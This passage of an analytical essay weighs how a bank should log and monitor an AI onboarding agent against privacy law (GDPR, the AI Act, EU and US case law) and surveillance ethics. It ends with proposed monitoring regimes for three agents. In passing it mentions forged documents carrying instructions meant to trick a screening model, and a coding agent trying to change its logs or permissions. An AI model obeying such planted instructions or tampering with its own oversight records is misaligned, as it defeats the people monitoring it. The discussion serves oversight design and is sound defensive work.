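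Screening an applicant's documents for hidden instructions would probably pass, because she can expect a bank to look for forgeries. Archiving the agent's guesses about her husband's finances for a year would probably fail, because he never dealt with the bank, the guesses may be wrong, and the log of tool calls is better evidence of what the agent did. With some exceptions, the bank must tell him within a month that it has obtained data about him. He can then object to any use based on legitimate interests, and the bank must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue or needs the data for a legal claim.

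Some processing also requires an impact assessment before it begins. The IDPC's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, guidance from the Maltese regulator, explains that the duty applies when processing is likely to create a high risk to people, particularly if it uses new technology. The GDPR lists three cases in *CHAPTER IV Controller and processor*:

- extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
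- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health data or criminal convictions
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area

The agent's credit assessments almost certainly fall under the first case. The second may also apply, because software that identifies people by comparing faces uses biometric data. Clerks at their desks aren't in a publicly accessible area, but joint guidance from European regulators lists systematic monitoring of employees' computers as likely to need an assessment. The bank has to describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. It can reuse most of its answers to the proportionality test, but it must review them when the risk changes, for example when the agent gains access to email.

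### Proposed changes to the GDPR

These rules may become looser. The Council of the European Union's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on a position on simplifying the EU's data-protection rules. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council would keep the definition of personal data but add an article on pseudonymised data, meaning data in which codes replace names. The same log might then be personal data for the bank, which can match the codes to names, but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone.

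The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports a much more critical reading from the privacy group noyb. The group says the proposal would presume that companies training or using AI have an overriding legitimate interest, and would regularly remove user IDs and IP addresses from the GDPR's protection. Both readings concern a negotiating position, and the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own. Even if noyb is right, a presumed legal basis wouldn't by itself allow the bank to collect unnecessary data or keep them indefinitely, because minimisation and storage limitation are separate principles.

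### How the AI Act's six months give way

Article 19 of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires providers to keep logs for at least six months unless other law, "in particular" data-protection law, provides otherwise. This exception is hard to apply because the GDPR doesn't set a fixed period.

One could argue that the exception never applies, because six months would be a legal obligation and keeping the whole log for that long would be necessary by definition. On a second reading, the bank would have to check whether anyone needs each item for six months, and delete it earlier if nobody does. This reading gives more effect to the reference to data-protection law, which under the first reading would matter only if a separate rule set an exact period. But the bank would risk a dispute with any authority that disagreed with its judgement. The courts have had little opportunity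 to settle the question, because the duty doesn't apply to systems like the bank's until December 2027.

The bank can avoid most of the conflict by logging that the agent queried a credit file, but not the report itself. Once the six-month minimum has passed, the bank needs another reason to keep even that entry.

### The EU's rulings on communications data

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled repeatedly on how long states may make telephone and internet companies keep records about everyone. Governments wanted the companies to keep location data and traffic data, which show who contacted whom, when and with what device.

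| Case | Measure | Retention period | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) | EU directive requiring retention of data on all users | 6 months to 2 years | Invalid |
| *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) | Swedish retention law with no exceptions, and a UK law under which ministers could order retention | 6 months in Sweden, up to 12 in the UK | States may not require general retention, but may target it at serious crime |
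| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | French and Belgian retention laws, and automated analysis in France | 1 year | General retention of traffic and location data only during a serious threat to national security |
| *SpaceNet* (2022) | German law covering fewer kinds of data | 10 weeks, or 4 for location | Incompatible with EU law despite the shorter period |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | French copyright authority's access to the names behind IP addresses | No longer than strictly necessary | Allowed under strict conditions |

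The 2014 judgment concerned a directive whose sole purpose was to fight serious crime, according to *EU Data Retention Directive*, an analysis by the US Library of Congress. The Court accepted that aim but objected to how the directive pursued it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Protection of personal data* (2024) says the directive covered everyone and all means of electronic communication without distinction, and set no objective criteria for access by the authorities. The directive also required every category of data to be kept for at least six months, regardless of its likely usefulness. The Court found that the directive did not destroy the "essence" of privacy, partly because it did not reveal the content of messages. An agent's trace does contain content, so a similar law for AI agents would be harder to defend.

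In *Tele2 Sverige*, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained why records without content can still be intrusive. Traffic and location data, taken together, can reveal a person's habits, movements and relationships, and the resulting profile is no less sensitive than the content of messages. People who don't know that a company is storing their data may also feel that they are under constant surveillance. According to the Human Rights Law Centre, the Swedish court had asked whether restricted access, proper security and a six-month limit could make general retention acceptable. The Court answered that even the fight against serious crime couldn't justify general retention.

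The Court allowed targeted retention. According to its press release, *The Members States may not impose a general obligation to retain data* (2016), a state must limit the categories of data, the means of communication, the people concerned and the retention period to what is strictly necessary. The state also needs objective evidence linking those people, or a particular area, to serious crime.

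The 2020 judgment, in a case brought partly by the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, set out several more options:

- During a serious threat to national security, a state may order general retention for a limited time, subject to review by a court or independent body. It can renew the order if the threat continues.
- It may require retention for particular groups or places, chosen on objective and non-discriminatory grounds, again for a limited time.
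- It may require companies to keep the IP addresses of all internet connections for a limited time, and to keep users' civil identities without a particular time limit.
- To investigate serious crime, it may order companies to freeze data they already hold.

The last option resembles freezing a rolling buffer. The judgment also bears on continuous monitoring, because France had required companies to scan everyone's traffic data automatically for signs of terrorism. The Court treated the scanning itself as a serious intrusion, allowed it only during a serious national-security threat, and required a person to re-examine every match before the authorities acted on it. A state therefore can't avoid these limits by scanning everyone's traffic without building an archive. Tzanou and Karyda (2022), in *Privacy International and Quadrature du Net*, ask whether that day's rulings amounted to "one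 step forward two steps back", since the Court had now accepted general retention in some circumstances.

In *SpaceNet*, the Court of Justice considered whether a short storage period could make general retention lawful. The German law required telephone and internet connection data to be stored for ten weeks and location data for four, according to eucrim's *CJEU*, and had been on hold since 2017. As SCL's *Court of Justice confirms EU law prevents general and indiscriminate retention* explains, the German court thought that storing less data for less time made precise conclusions about people's lives less likely. The Court of Justice disagreed because even a few weeks of such data can be revealing. Four weeks is almost as long as Anthropic's 30 days, so a short retention period is not enough to make a legal duty to record everyone acceptable.

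The Court of Justice of the European Union was more permissive in its April 2024 ruling, *La Quadrature du Net and Others*. French copyright holders collected the IP addresses of people who appeared to be sharing works illegally, and a public authority wanted to find out their names. The court allowed this, but only if companies stored names, IP addresses and other data separately, so that nobody could combine them into a profile. Officials could use the addresses only to identify suspects, not to follow what they did online. For repeat offenders, a court or independent body had to approve linking the name to the works involved. An independent body also had to check regularly that the system was secure and detected offences reliably.

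La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) called the judgment a major U-turn that permits mass, automated access to IP addresses for petty purposes. eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* calls it a partial departure from the Court's strict approach. This milder description fits better, because the Court still required separate storage and independent review for repeat offenders. But La Quadrature du Net is right that the authority doesn't need a judge's approval to identify someone the first time. The judgment could also influence new legislation. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* noted in April 2025 that the European Commission was expected to propose data-retention rules in 2026.

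The bank could use two of these safeguards voluntarily. It could store the list that matches codes to applicants' names separately from the traces, so that a reviewer could study the surname error without learning who the applicants are beyond what their surnames reveal. It could also ask an outside auditor to check whether its monitoring is secure and whether it detects anything.

### State mandates and company policies

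In these rulings, the Court interprets a provision that lets member states pass laws restricting the confidentiality of communications. It reads the provision in the light of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU institutions and, when they apply EU law, member states. A company that chooses to keep its own logs isn't legislating, so the rulings don't determine whether doing so is lawful.

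There are good reasons to treat the state more strictly than a bank. An applicant who dislikes the bank's logging can at least try another bank, but if a law requires every telephone company to record its customers, they can't avoid being recorded by switching companies. The records are also meant for authorities that can prosecute those customers.

In *Tele2 Sverige*, the Court of Justice of the European Union noted that the confidentiality of communications also protects people against private bodies. Without consent, a telephone company may generally keep traffic data only for purposes such as billing, and must erase or anonymise the data once the time for disputing the bill has passed. The bank's agent is probably not a communications service, because it processes applications rather than carrying messages between people. The GDPR is therefore the main limit on what the bank may keep.

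The rulings matter more to governments considering a logging mandate for AI. A law that made every AI provider keep all prompts and outputs for six months, in case the police needed them, would repeat most of the faults of the directive struck down in 2014. It would also cover the content of communications, which the directive did not. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court held that giving authorities generalised access to such content damages the essence of the right to privacy, which no public aim can justify.

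Like the directive, the AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, whether or not a run was suspicious. But the Act's requirement covers only high-risk systems, lets the provider choose which events to log and leaves the logs with the company. It is meant to make the system safe, not to investigate the people in the logs, and authorities must give reasons when they request access. These differences, together with the exception for data-protection law, would probably let the requirement survive a legal challenge. The defense would be weaker if standards bodies or regulators came to expect complete traces.

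### Monitoring employees

The bank's clerks are in a weaker position than its applicants because they can't easily choose another employer. The European Court of Human Rights set out how to assess workplace monitoring in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had asked an engineer to open a messaging account for customers' questions. It recorded his messages for about a week, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use of the account.

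The company had banned personal use of its equipment, but the Court held by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect the engineer's privacy. They had not properly established whether he knew about the monitoring in advance, or whether the company had a good enough reason to read the messages. The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, so the Court was judging how Romania had dealt with the company's conduct. National courts should consider six factors, which the bank can apply to its clerks' traces:

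| Factor | Question for the bank |
|---|---|
| Notice | Did clerks know in advance that the bank might examine their runs, and how? |
| Extent | Does the bank count queries or read prompts? For how many clerks, for how long, and who sees the results? |
| Reasons | Is there a legitimate reason, and a stronger one if someone reads the content? |
| Milder methods | Would the access log answer the question without the prompts? |
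| Consequences | Might the clerk lose her job, and does the bank use the results only for the stated aim? |
| Safeguards | Can anyone read the content before the clerk has received notice? |

These factors don't stop the bank from logging every run. But a general sentence in the staff handbook about "monitoring for security" would be poor notice if managers could read everything a clerk typed.

*López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019) shows when an employer may monitor staff without giving full notice. A supermarket manager found losses of up to about €25,000 a month. He told staff about the visible cameras he installed at the entrances, but not about the hidden ones at the tills. After ten days, the footage had shown several employees stealing, and the company dismissed them. The Grand Chamber found, by 14 votes to 3, that their right to privacy had not been violated.

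The judges accepted the secrecy because the manager had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct and had suffered substantial losses. The hidden cameras covered only the tills, where employees were in public view, and few people watched the footage before the employees learned about it. The employer hadn't decided in advance how long to film, but stopped once it had identified those responsible. The Court warned that the slightest suspicion of theft would not be enough to justify secret filming.

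If the bank has evidence that someone at one branch is running credit checks on neighbours, this judgment supports secretly checking that branch's credit queries for two weeks. It gives less support for secretly reading the clerks' prompts, which are closer to the messages in *Bărbulescu* than to the supermarket's footage of people at tills. The Court's last factor is meant to stop employers from reading content without prior notice. The bank can reduce the risk by telling all clerks that it may investigate their use of the agent, without announcing each investigation.

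### Bulk collection with safeguards

The main counterargument to the case against blanket collection comes from the same court's judgment in *Big Brother Watch*, where the judges accepted that bulk interception can be lawful and that states may need it to discover threats they don't yet know about. The need to find unknown threats is also the best argument for recording every agent run, because a targeted check starts with a known signal.

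In exchange, the Court required safeguards from beginning to end. A body independent of the government must authorise bulk interception at the start, and domestic law must define:

- the grounds for interception and the circumstances in which the services may intercept someone's communications
- how they obtain authorisation, and how they select, examine and use material
- the precautions for passing material to others
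- the limits on how long they may intercept and store it, and when they must erase it
- independent supervision during the operation, and review afterwards

The UK's system failed this test for three reasons. A minister, not an independent body, authorised the warrants. Warrant applications didn't describe the categories of search terms. And the services could use search terms linked to a particular person without first getting internal approval. These faults concerned who decided to collect the data and how staff searched them, not how much data the services collected.

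Under the judgment, an archive still needs proper controls. If the bank records every run, the equivalent controls would be approval of the programme by someone outside the monitoring team, a list of permitted kinds of search, and separate approval before anyone searches for a named clerk. The comparison is limited, though, because bulk interception was meant to find threats such as terrorism. Detecting misspelled surnames is a less serious aim, so it would justify only a much less intrusive programme.

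### Scope and duration in US search law

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable government searches. The Supreme Court's judgment in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968) shows how limited suspicion can justify a limited search. A police officer in Cleveland watched two men walk past the same shop window about a dozen times between them. He suspected they were planning a robbery, stopped them and patted their outer clothing. He reached inside only where he had felt a gun.

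The Court upheld the search even though the officer lacked the stronger evidence needed for an arrest. It asked whether he was justified in starting the search, and whether the search went no further than that justification allowed. A suspicion that a man is armed allows an officer to feel for weapons, but not to read his letters. Similarly, if the bank suspects an error with double surnames, it can reasonably check how the agent recorded those names, but the suspicion doesn't justify reading the clerks' other conversations.

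Later cases applied the same reasoning to time. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), an officer had finished dealing with a traffic offence but held the driver for another seven or eight minutes until a dog could sniff the car for drugs. The Court held that police may not extend a completed stop without reasonable suspicion of another offence. The ruling supports ending a targeted check once reviewers have answered its question, even if the authorised two weeks aren't over.

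In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining even seven days of a person's mobile-phone location data is a search and generally requires a warrant. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's data, nearly 13,000 location points, without a warrant. The Court did not decide whether they would also need one for a period shorter than seven days.

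Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that phone companies kept location records for up to five years, so the police could reconstruct someone's past movements without deciding in advance to follow him. Blanket logging raises the same concern. A bank that keeps traces for a year can investigate a clerk whom nobody suspected when she did the work, and the retention period determines how far back it can search.

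US law also allows some inspections without suspicion of a particular person. Los Angeles required hotels to keep details about their guests, including names, vehicles and payment methods, for 90 days and to show them to the police on demand. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because owners couldn't have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment. Under the ruling, the police don't need to suspect a particular hotel, and an administrative subpoena is enough if the owner can challenge it.

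The hotel owners had not challenged the duty to keep the records, whereas in the European cases the duty to keep data was itself the main intrusion. An American law that required AI companies to keep logs for 90 days might therefore face fewer constitutional objections than a similar European law, as long as the companies could contest demands for access.

### Private companies and the Fourth Amendment

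The bank is not part of the government, so the Fourth Amendment doesn't limit what it records for its own purposes. An American bank could keep every clerk's prompts for ten years without violating the amendment, although wiretapping, privacy and employment laws might restrict this. The four Supreme Court cases above are therefore only an analogy for the bank's own monitoring.

The Fourth Amendment can apply if the government uses a company to carry out a search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal regulations required private railways to test staff for drugs after serious accidents and authorised further tests in other circumstances. The Court held that the amendment covered even the optional tests, because the government had actively encouraged them, but it upheld the testing as reasonable. A law that made AI companies search their customers' traces for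 crimes could raise the same issue, but a company's own decision to search them normally would not.

The police may need a warrant to obtain logs that a company has chosen to keep. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment protection for their banks' records about them. Congress later added some protection by statute. In *Carpenter*, the Court refused to extend *Miller* to phone location data, which people don't really choose to share and which reveals much more about their lives than bank records do. Months of someone's conversations with a general assistant may reveal as much as location data, so they have a stronger claim to protection than an onboarding agent's trace of a single account application, which is partly an ordinary bank record.

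### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A private lawsuit can also turn old logs to new uses. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output data that it would otherwise have deleted, because the *New York Times* and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright claims. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) describes who the order covered:

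| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| API customers without zero data retention | API customers using zero data retention |

OpenAI normally removes deleted chats and API content from its systems within 30 days, but the order required it to keep them indefinitely. OpenAI stored the data separately and let only a small, audited legal and security team access it, for legal purposes. It appealed, arguing that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its promises to users.

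The obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. In October, OpenAI said that it was still holding some data from April to September because the *New York Times* continued to demand them, although it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI could therefore still have a chat in October that a user had deleted in May.

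The publishers argued that deleted chats should be preserved too, because people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete their chats, and a sample of surviving chats could therefore be misleading. This is a reason to preserve a random sample of the deleted chats, but not obviously all of them. For the later search for evidence, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations from its stored logs. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

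None of those users had talked to ChatGPT to provide evidence in a copyright case. Strict internal rules on how logs may be used can prevent a company from reusing them on its own initiative, but a court can still order a new use. The order also created a legal conflict over European users' data. The GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a basis for keeping data only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so a company under an American court order would need another basis, such as legitimate interests.

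If applicants sued the bank for discrimination, a court might likewise order it to stop deleting its agent's traces. The bank could ask to preserve only the traces for the relevant applications, or for a random sample if the claim concerned a general pattern, and to replace names with codes. The court would be more likely to agree if the bank already stored the traces in a form that let it separate one group of applications from the rest. Neither side could use passport scans or reasoning that the bank had properly deleted before it had reason to expect a lawsuit, even if an applicant needed them to prove her case.

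## Weighing safety against intrusion

The law forbids some monitoring and requires some, but it leaves the bank a wide choice between recording every application in detail and recording little until something seems wrong. Philosophers who write about surveillance disagree about which approach treats people better, and part of the disagreement depends on facts the bank can check.

### Evidence before scrutiny

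The argument for targeting starts from the idea that people who have given no sign of wrongdoing should be left alone. Macnish (2014), in *Just Surveillance*, develops this argument from the ethics of war, in which soldiers may attack combatants but not civilians. He proposes nine principles, seven of which govern the decision to watch someone: a just cause, the right intention, a proper authority, necessity, an open declaration, a reasonable chance of success and proportionality. The other two require that the methods also be proportionate and that they distinguish legitimate targets from everyone else.

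One of Macnish's examples is Hewlett-Packard, which monitored employees' phone calls to find out who was leaking information. He accepts that a company may have a just cause for protecting commercial secrets. But if Hewlett-Packard had monitored its whole workforce, it would have listened to many innocent people's calls to doctors, banks and spouses to catch one person, which may be disproportionate.

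Legitimate targets are hard to identify because investigators often watch people to find out whether they are guilty. Macnish therefore judges the decision to watch someone by the evidence available beforehand. Strong evidence justifies watching a person who turns out to be innocent, while watching without any evidence is wrong even if the person turns out to be guilty.

For the bank, this means nobody should open a clerk's prompts without evidence about that clerk. But the thief who ran two extra credit checks a day would show up only in a count of checks with no matching application, and the bank has to record every clerk's checks to produce that count.

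Macnish's principles overlap with the four questions of the proportionality test but add some that can be missed when applying the test. The bank must also ask who may do the reading, whether it has told people, and whether its stated aim is the real one.

Several scholars replied to Macnish in the same journal. Eric Stoddart objected that surveillance is too broad a term to have its own ethics, and that Macnish had left out consent. In *Response*, Macnish (2014) answered that medicine and business are just as broad, and that his theory covers only adults who have not consented. That restriction matters little here, since the applicant's husband never consented and the clerks can hardly refuse. Elin Palm wanted a further principle that organisations should replace overly intrusive systems with milder ones. Macnish replied that his existing principles apply for as long as the surveillance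 lasts, so it should stop once it has achieved its aim. A review date gives the bank an occasion to check whether it has.

### The case for treating everyone alike

Hadjimatheou (2014), in *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance*, argues that untargeted surveillance often treats people less like suspects than the alternatives do. Stigma comes from being singled out. An airport that sends every passenger through a metal detector implies nothing about any of them, whereas pulling one passenger out of the queue implies that something about him is suspicious. She compares the approaches roughly as follows:

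| | Everyone | People who fit a profile | Individuals under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example at the bank | Screen every application | Read the files of applicants from one country | Read one clerk's credit queries after a complaint |
| Stigma | Lowest | High | Highest |
| Risk of discrimination | Low | Highest | Low |
| Intrusion | Usually shallow, on many people | In between | Deep, on few people |
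| Risk of new uses for the data | Higher | Higher | Lowest |
| Main strength | Deterring rule-breakers | Costs less than checking everyone | Finding rule-breakers |

Profiling comes out worst because it relies on generalisations about groups, and discretion adds to the danger. Hadjimatheou describes a British anti-terrorism power that let police stop people on a hunch. It appears to have led to discrimination against Asian and Muslim people, and as few as 0.6% of the searches in 2008/9 ended in an arrest. Searching everyone or requiring real evidence would have left less room for prejudice. If the bank's reviewers choose which files to open, they should follow a written trigger or a random draw, never their instinct.

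Her other argument is that people who benefit from a set of rules should share the burden of enforcing them. In the UK, everyone who applies to work with children undergoes the same background check, although women are very rarely dangerous to children. Checking only men would cost less, but it would stigmatise men and lead people to trust women too much.

Hadjimatheou thinks blanket surveillance works best for enforcing the rules of one institution or activity, and that targeting suits criminal law, which people can break anywhere and in countless ways. She also accepts that large stores of data attract new uses, such as the use of British number-plate camera records to identify people near protests. *D4.10 Synthesis report from WP4*, from a European research project, is more sceptical of prevention, arguing that preventive surveillance against terrorism and organised crime needs more justification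 than the investigation of a crime.

Hadjimatheou's reasons apply more to some people in the bank's traces than to others. Airport screening is tolerable partly because passengers know about it, can pack accordingly and get a safer flight in return. The clerk and the applicant are in a similar position if the bank explains its monitoring clearly. The husband isn't, because he didn't choose to deal with the bank and had no chance to prepare. Monitoring everyone in the same way can also intrude on some people more than others. Hadjimatheou mentions scanners that force passengers to reveal a prosthesis, and a full trace will reveal far more about an applicant who explains a gap in her income by describing an illness.

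Deterrence, the main benefit she claims for blanket surveillance, works on only some of the bank's problems. A clerk who knows that software matches every credit check to an application has a reason not to spy on a neighbour. But the agent doesn't choose to misread double surnames, so there is nothing to deter. For errors like this, the bank can justify blanket recording only by what the recordings help it find or explain.

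Hadjimatheou and Macnish disagree less about people reviewing records than their general positions suggest. Hadjimatheou treats street cameras as a combination of approaches because they record everyone, but officials watch only the recordings that may bear on a known incident. Most of the moral risk arises when someone examines a person's movements, and Macnish's demand for prior evidence can also be met at that stage. The two still disagree about the archive of recordings of people whom nobody has yet had a reason to examine.

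### Whether the information fits its setting

A person may be happy for one organisation to know something and appalled if another finds out. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, builds on this fact a theory of privacy in which information should move in ways that suit the setting where people shared it. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a patient, who would appropriately tell a doctor about his physical condition but not his salary.

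*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) presents a later version of the theory, which describes each flow of information by five things: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. The applicant sends her passport scan to the bank so that it can confirm who she is. If a compliance officer looks at the scan for that purpose, the flow matches the applicant's expectations. But if the bank puts the scan in a log that an AI vendor's engineers use to improve a product, both the recipient and the terms have changed.

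Under this method, intrusion depends on who receives the information as well as how much is logged. A complete trace that stays with the compliance team may be less objectionable than three lines about the husband's debts sent to the clerk's manager.

Critics doubt that the theory can settle hard cases. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) argues that the theory would systematically favour data-hungry corporations if it were used as a legal standard. It also mentions Birnhack, Prégent and Rule, who separately argued that the theory is ambiguous and doesn't give determinate results. Both problems could arise in the bank's case. Few people have settled expectations about an agent's reasoning trace, and if every bank archives such traces for five years, customers may come to expect it. The bank should therefore use the five items to spot a changed flow, and then decide on other grounds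 whether the change is justified.

Low-level logs can also reveal sensitive information. Anyone who knows that tool 14 is the credit database can read a list of times and tool numbers from the agent's runs as a record of whose finances the bank examined and when. Yet the list seems to have no meaning on its own, and so escapes the norms of any setting, as Nissenbaum points out about bare GPS coordinates.

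### When only software reads

No person will ever read most traces, so how intrusive monitoring is depends largely on whether screening by software is an intrusion at all. In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, Macnish (2018) argues that privacy is lost only when someone actually accesses the information. He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning to find it on a stranger's table. She hands it back and says she didn't open it. In his view, he lost control of the diary but kept his privacy, because she hadn't read it.

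The rival view, which Macnish associates mainly with the philosopher Julie Inness, defines privacy as control. On that view, he lost privacy as soon as the stranger had the diary. The choice of definition determines whether a bank invades a million people's privacy by archiving their files unread.

Macnish argues that taking control of people's information makes them vulnerable even if nobody reads it, and that this harm may be greater than that of an actual loss of privacy. Because people can't know whether anyone has looked, it is prudent for them to behave as if someone had. So even if defenders of blanket logging are right that privacy is lost only when someone reads the logs, that doesn't show the archive is harmless, and they still owe the applicants a justification.

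David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, defended automated reading on more practical grounds, arguing that computers don't get curious, according to Open Rights Group's *Automate and chill*. The article adds that computers also can't be bribed or blackmailed, but counters that European data-protection law makes no distinction between access by machines and access by people. Europe's highest court later treated automated scanning as an intrusion in itself.

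Omand's defence still has some force, because software won't recognise a neighbour's name in a credit file and gossip about it. But the article also listed falling for tricks among the human weaknesses that computers lack, and that is out of date for AI models. A forged document can contain instructions meant to trick the screening model as easily as the agent.

Chopra and White, in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, offer a better test, which is what an artificial agent that reads someone's data is able and empowered to do. They consider it irrelevant that only an artificial agent has read the data. A filter that checks a passport for hidden text and keeps no record of it can do little to the applicant, but a model that reads the same passport, writes a description of her and can suspend her application has much of the power of a human official. Kerr, in *Schrödinger's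 Robot*, finds it odd that privacy law disregards machines when they now outperform experts at some tasks.

The bank can measure the chance that its software will pass a file to a person. If a screen wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, each innocent applicant has a one-in-100 chance that a reviewer will open her file. With the second classifier described earlier, the chance is about one in 10,000. A lower false-positive rate protects privacy as well as saving reviewers' time, and the bank should publish its rate in the notice to applicants.

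### Do people hold back when they are watched?

Macnish's point about prudence implies that people who think someone may be reading will avoid lawful but sensitive subjects. Researchers call this a chilling effect. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American and British internet surveillance.

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the revelations, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell suddenly by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the method, and groups of less sensitive articles did not show the same drop. The economists Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker asked people to rate how sensitive 282 search terms were, then studied Google searches for those terms in 11 countries. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble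 with the US government.

Both studies observed what people did, which is better evidence than what they say they would do. But neither could assign surveillance at random, so other news may explain part of the change. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, for example, probably raised interest in terrorism just before the revelations.

An experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff avoided that problem. She reminded a randomly chosen group of her 255 participants that the government might monitor their online activity, and then asked all of them whether they would comment on a Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made some participants, particularly those who considered the surveillance justified, less willing to express an opinion they believed to be unpopular. The study measured willingness to speak, not actual posts.

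These studies concern governments, which can prosecute people. Research on workplaces is closer to the situation of bank clerks, whose employer can dismiss them. In a 2022 meta-analysis of electronic monitoring, Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples with a total of 23,461 workers. They found essentially no relation between monitoring and performance (a correlation of −0.01), and slightly more stress among monitored workers (0.11). The effect on stress is small, but the evidence that monitoring improves performance is even weaker.

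People can hold back only if they realise that someone may be reading. In a 2025 study, Jabari Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had used general chatbots for their mental health. Some wrongly believed that the law protected these conversations as it protects those with a therapist. The sample is too small to show how common this mistake is, but it suggests that when monitoring has no chilling effect, the reason may be that users don't know about it. In that case, the lack of a chilling effect doesn't justify the monitoring.

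Organisations do know the terms, and some, such as the ARC Prize Foundation and Booz Allen, limited their work with Anthropic's models because of the 30-day rule. In these cases, people gave up or moved lawful work because of logging, although the cases involve trade secrets more than personal privacy.

The bank could measure the effect on its own clerks by introducing monitoring in half its branches a few months before the others. Suppose clerks now ask the agent an extra question about an unclear document in 10% of runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 9% at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need about 13,500 runs in each group. At 4,000 applications a day, that would take about a week, but the trial should last longer because clerks have habits, so runs by the same clerk aren't independent. The same comparison would show whether unnecessary credit checks became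 rarer, which is how Hadjimatheou says deterrence should be measured.

### Watching an agent instead of a person

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Surveillance Ethics* defines surveillance as close and sustained attention to another person. Checking an agent's log to see whether it sent a credit query to the right database isn't surveillance in that sense, but monitoring becomes surveillance when someone uses the same log to study the clerk who started the run.

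The bank can often monitor the agent's actions without keeping much of what people told it. Suppose each log entry records the time, the tool, a coded target and the result, and takes up 200 bytes. Forty steps then need 8 kilobytes, which is 4% of the text in the full trace assumed earlier and a far smaller share of the trace once the scans are included. These entries can show that the agent queried a file without permission, but not that it misunderstood a bank statement.

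The bank can also single out every run of one model version, or every use of one tool, without implying anything about an applicant. This removes much of Hadjimatheou's objection to targeting, as long as the bank selects runs by features of the agent. The check on double surnames is a borderline case. It is meant to protect applicants with those names, but reviewers would open more files from Spanish and Portuguese families than from others. The bank can reduce the imbalance by reading an equal number of files from applicants with single surnames, which it needs to do anyway to find out whether the error rate is lower for them.

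An agent's trace can contain people's personal data even when the monitoring is aimed only at the agent. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) call this the traceability paradox in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, their report on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026. A medical agent that could make a catastrophic error must leave an audit trail, but that trail may contain intimate details about patients. Logs that companies keep to protect people can therefore become a form of surveillance.

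Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered audit trails, access that depends on the reader's role, and different retention periods for routine data and evidence. They would judge such a system by whether each party can answer the questions it is entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information. The applicant might ask "Why did you refuse me?", which requires the full record of one run to answer. An auditor might ask "How often does the agent query files it doesn't need?", which requires only the action entries from many runs.

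### Three deployments

The answers to the four questions depend on the agent. The proposals below are for a meeting-notes agent with no access to other files, the bank's onboarding agent, and a security firm's coding agent that attacks clients' systems, with their permission, to find weaknesses. The proposed monitoring periods are only starting points for a decision.

| | Meeting-notes agent | Onboarding agent | Coding agent |
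|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Log the time, version, recipients and errors of every run, but no content | Log every tool call and outcome; screen documents and calls before they take effect | Log every trace, command and network connection, including in tests; screen commands before they run |
| Trigger for a closer check | A correction, a summary sent to someone not invited, or a model update | Any of the six triggers described earlier | Contact with a system not on the permitted list, unfamiliar credentials, or an attempt to change logs or permissions |
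| Retention period | Recordings 7 days; log 30 days | Reasoning and scans 30 days; weak signals 90 days; tool calls and risk notes 6 months; a random 1% of traces 1 year | Full traces 90 days; commands and connections 1 year |
| Readers | People who attended; a technician if the organiser agrees | Compliance reviewers who don't manage the clerks | On-call security staff who don't run the agent but can stop it |
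| Review date | Six months after launch | September 2027, and whenever the agent gains a tool | Every three months, and before any switch to a more capable model |

In all three cases, records that someone has frozen for an investigation stay until it closes, up to a fixed outer limit.

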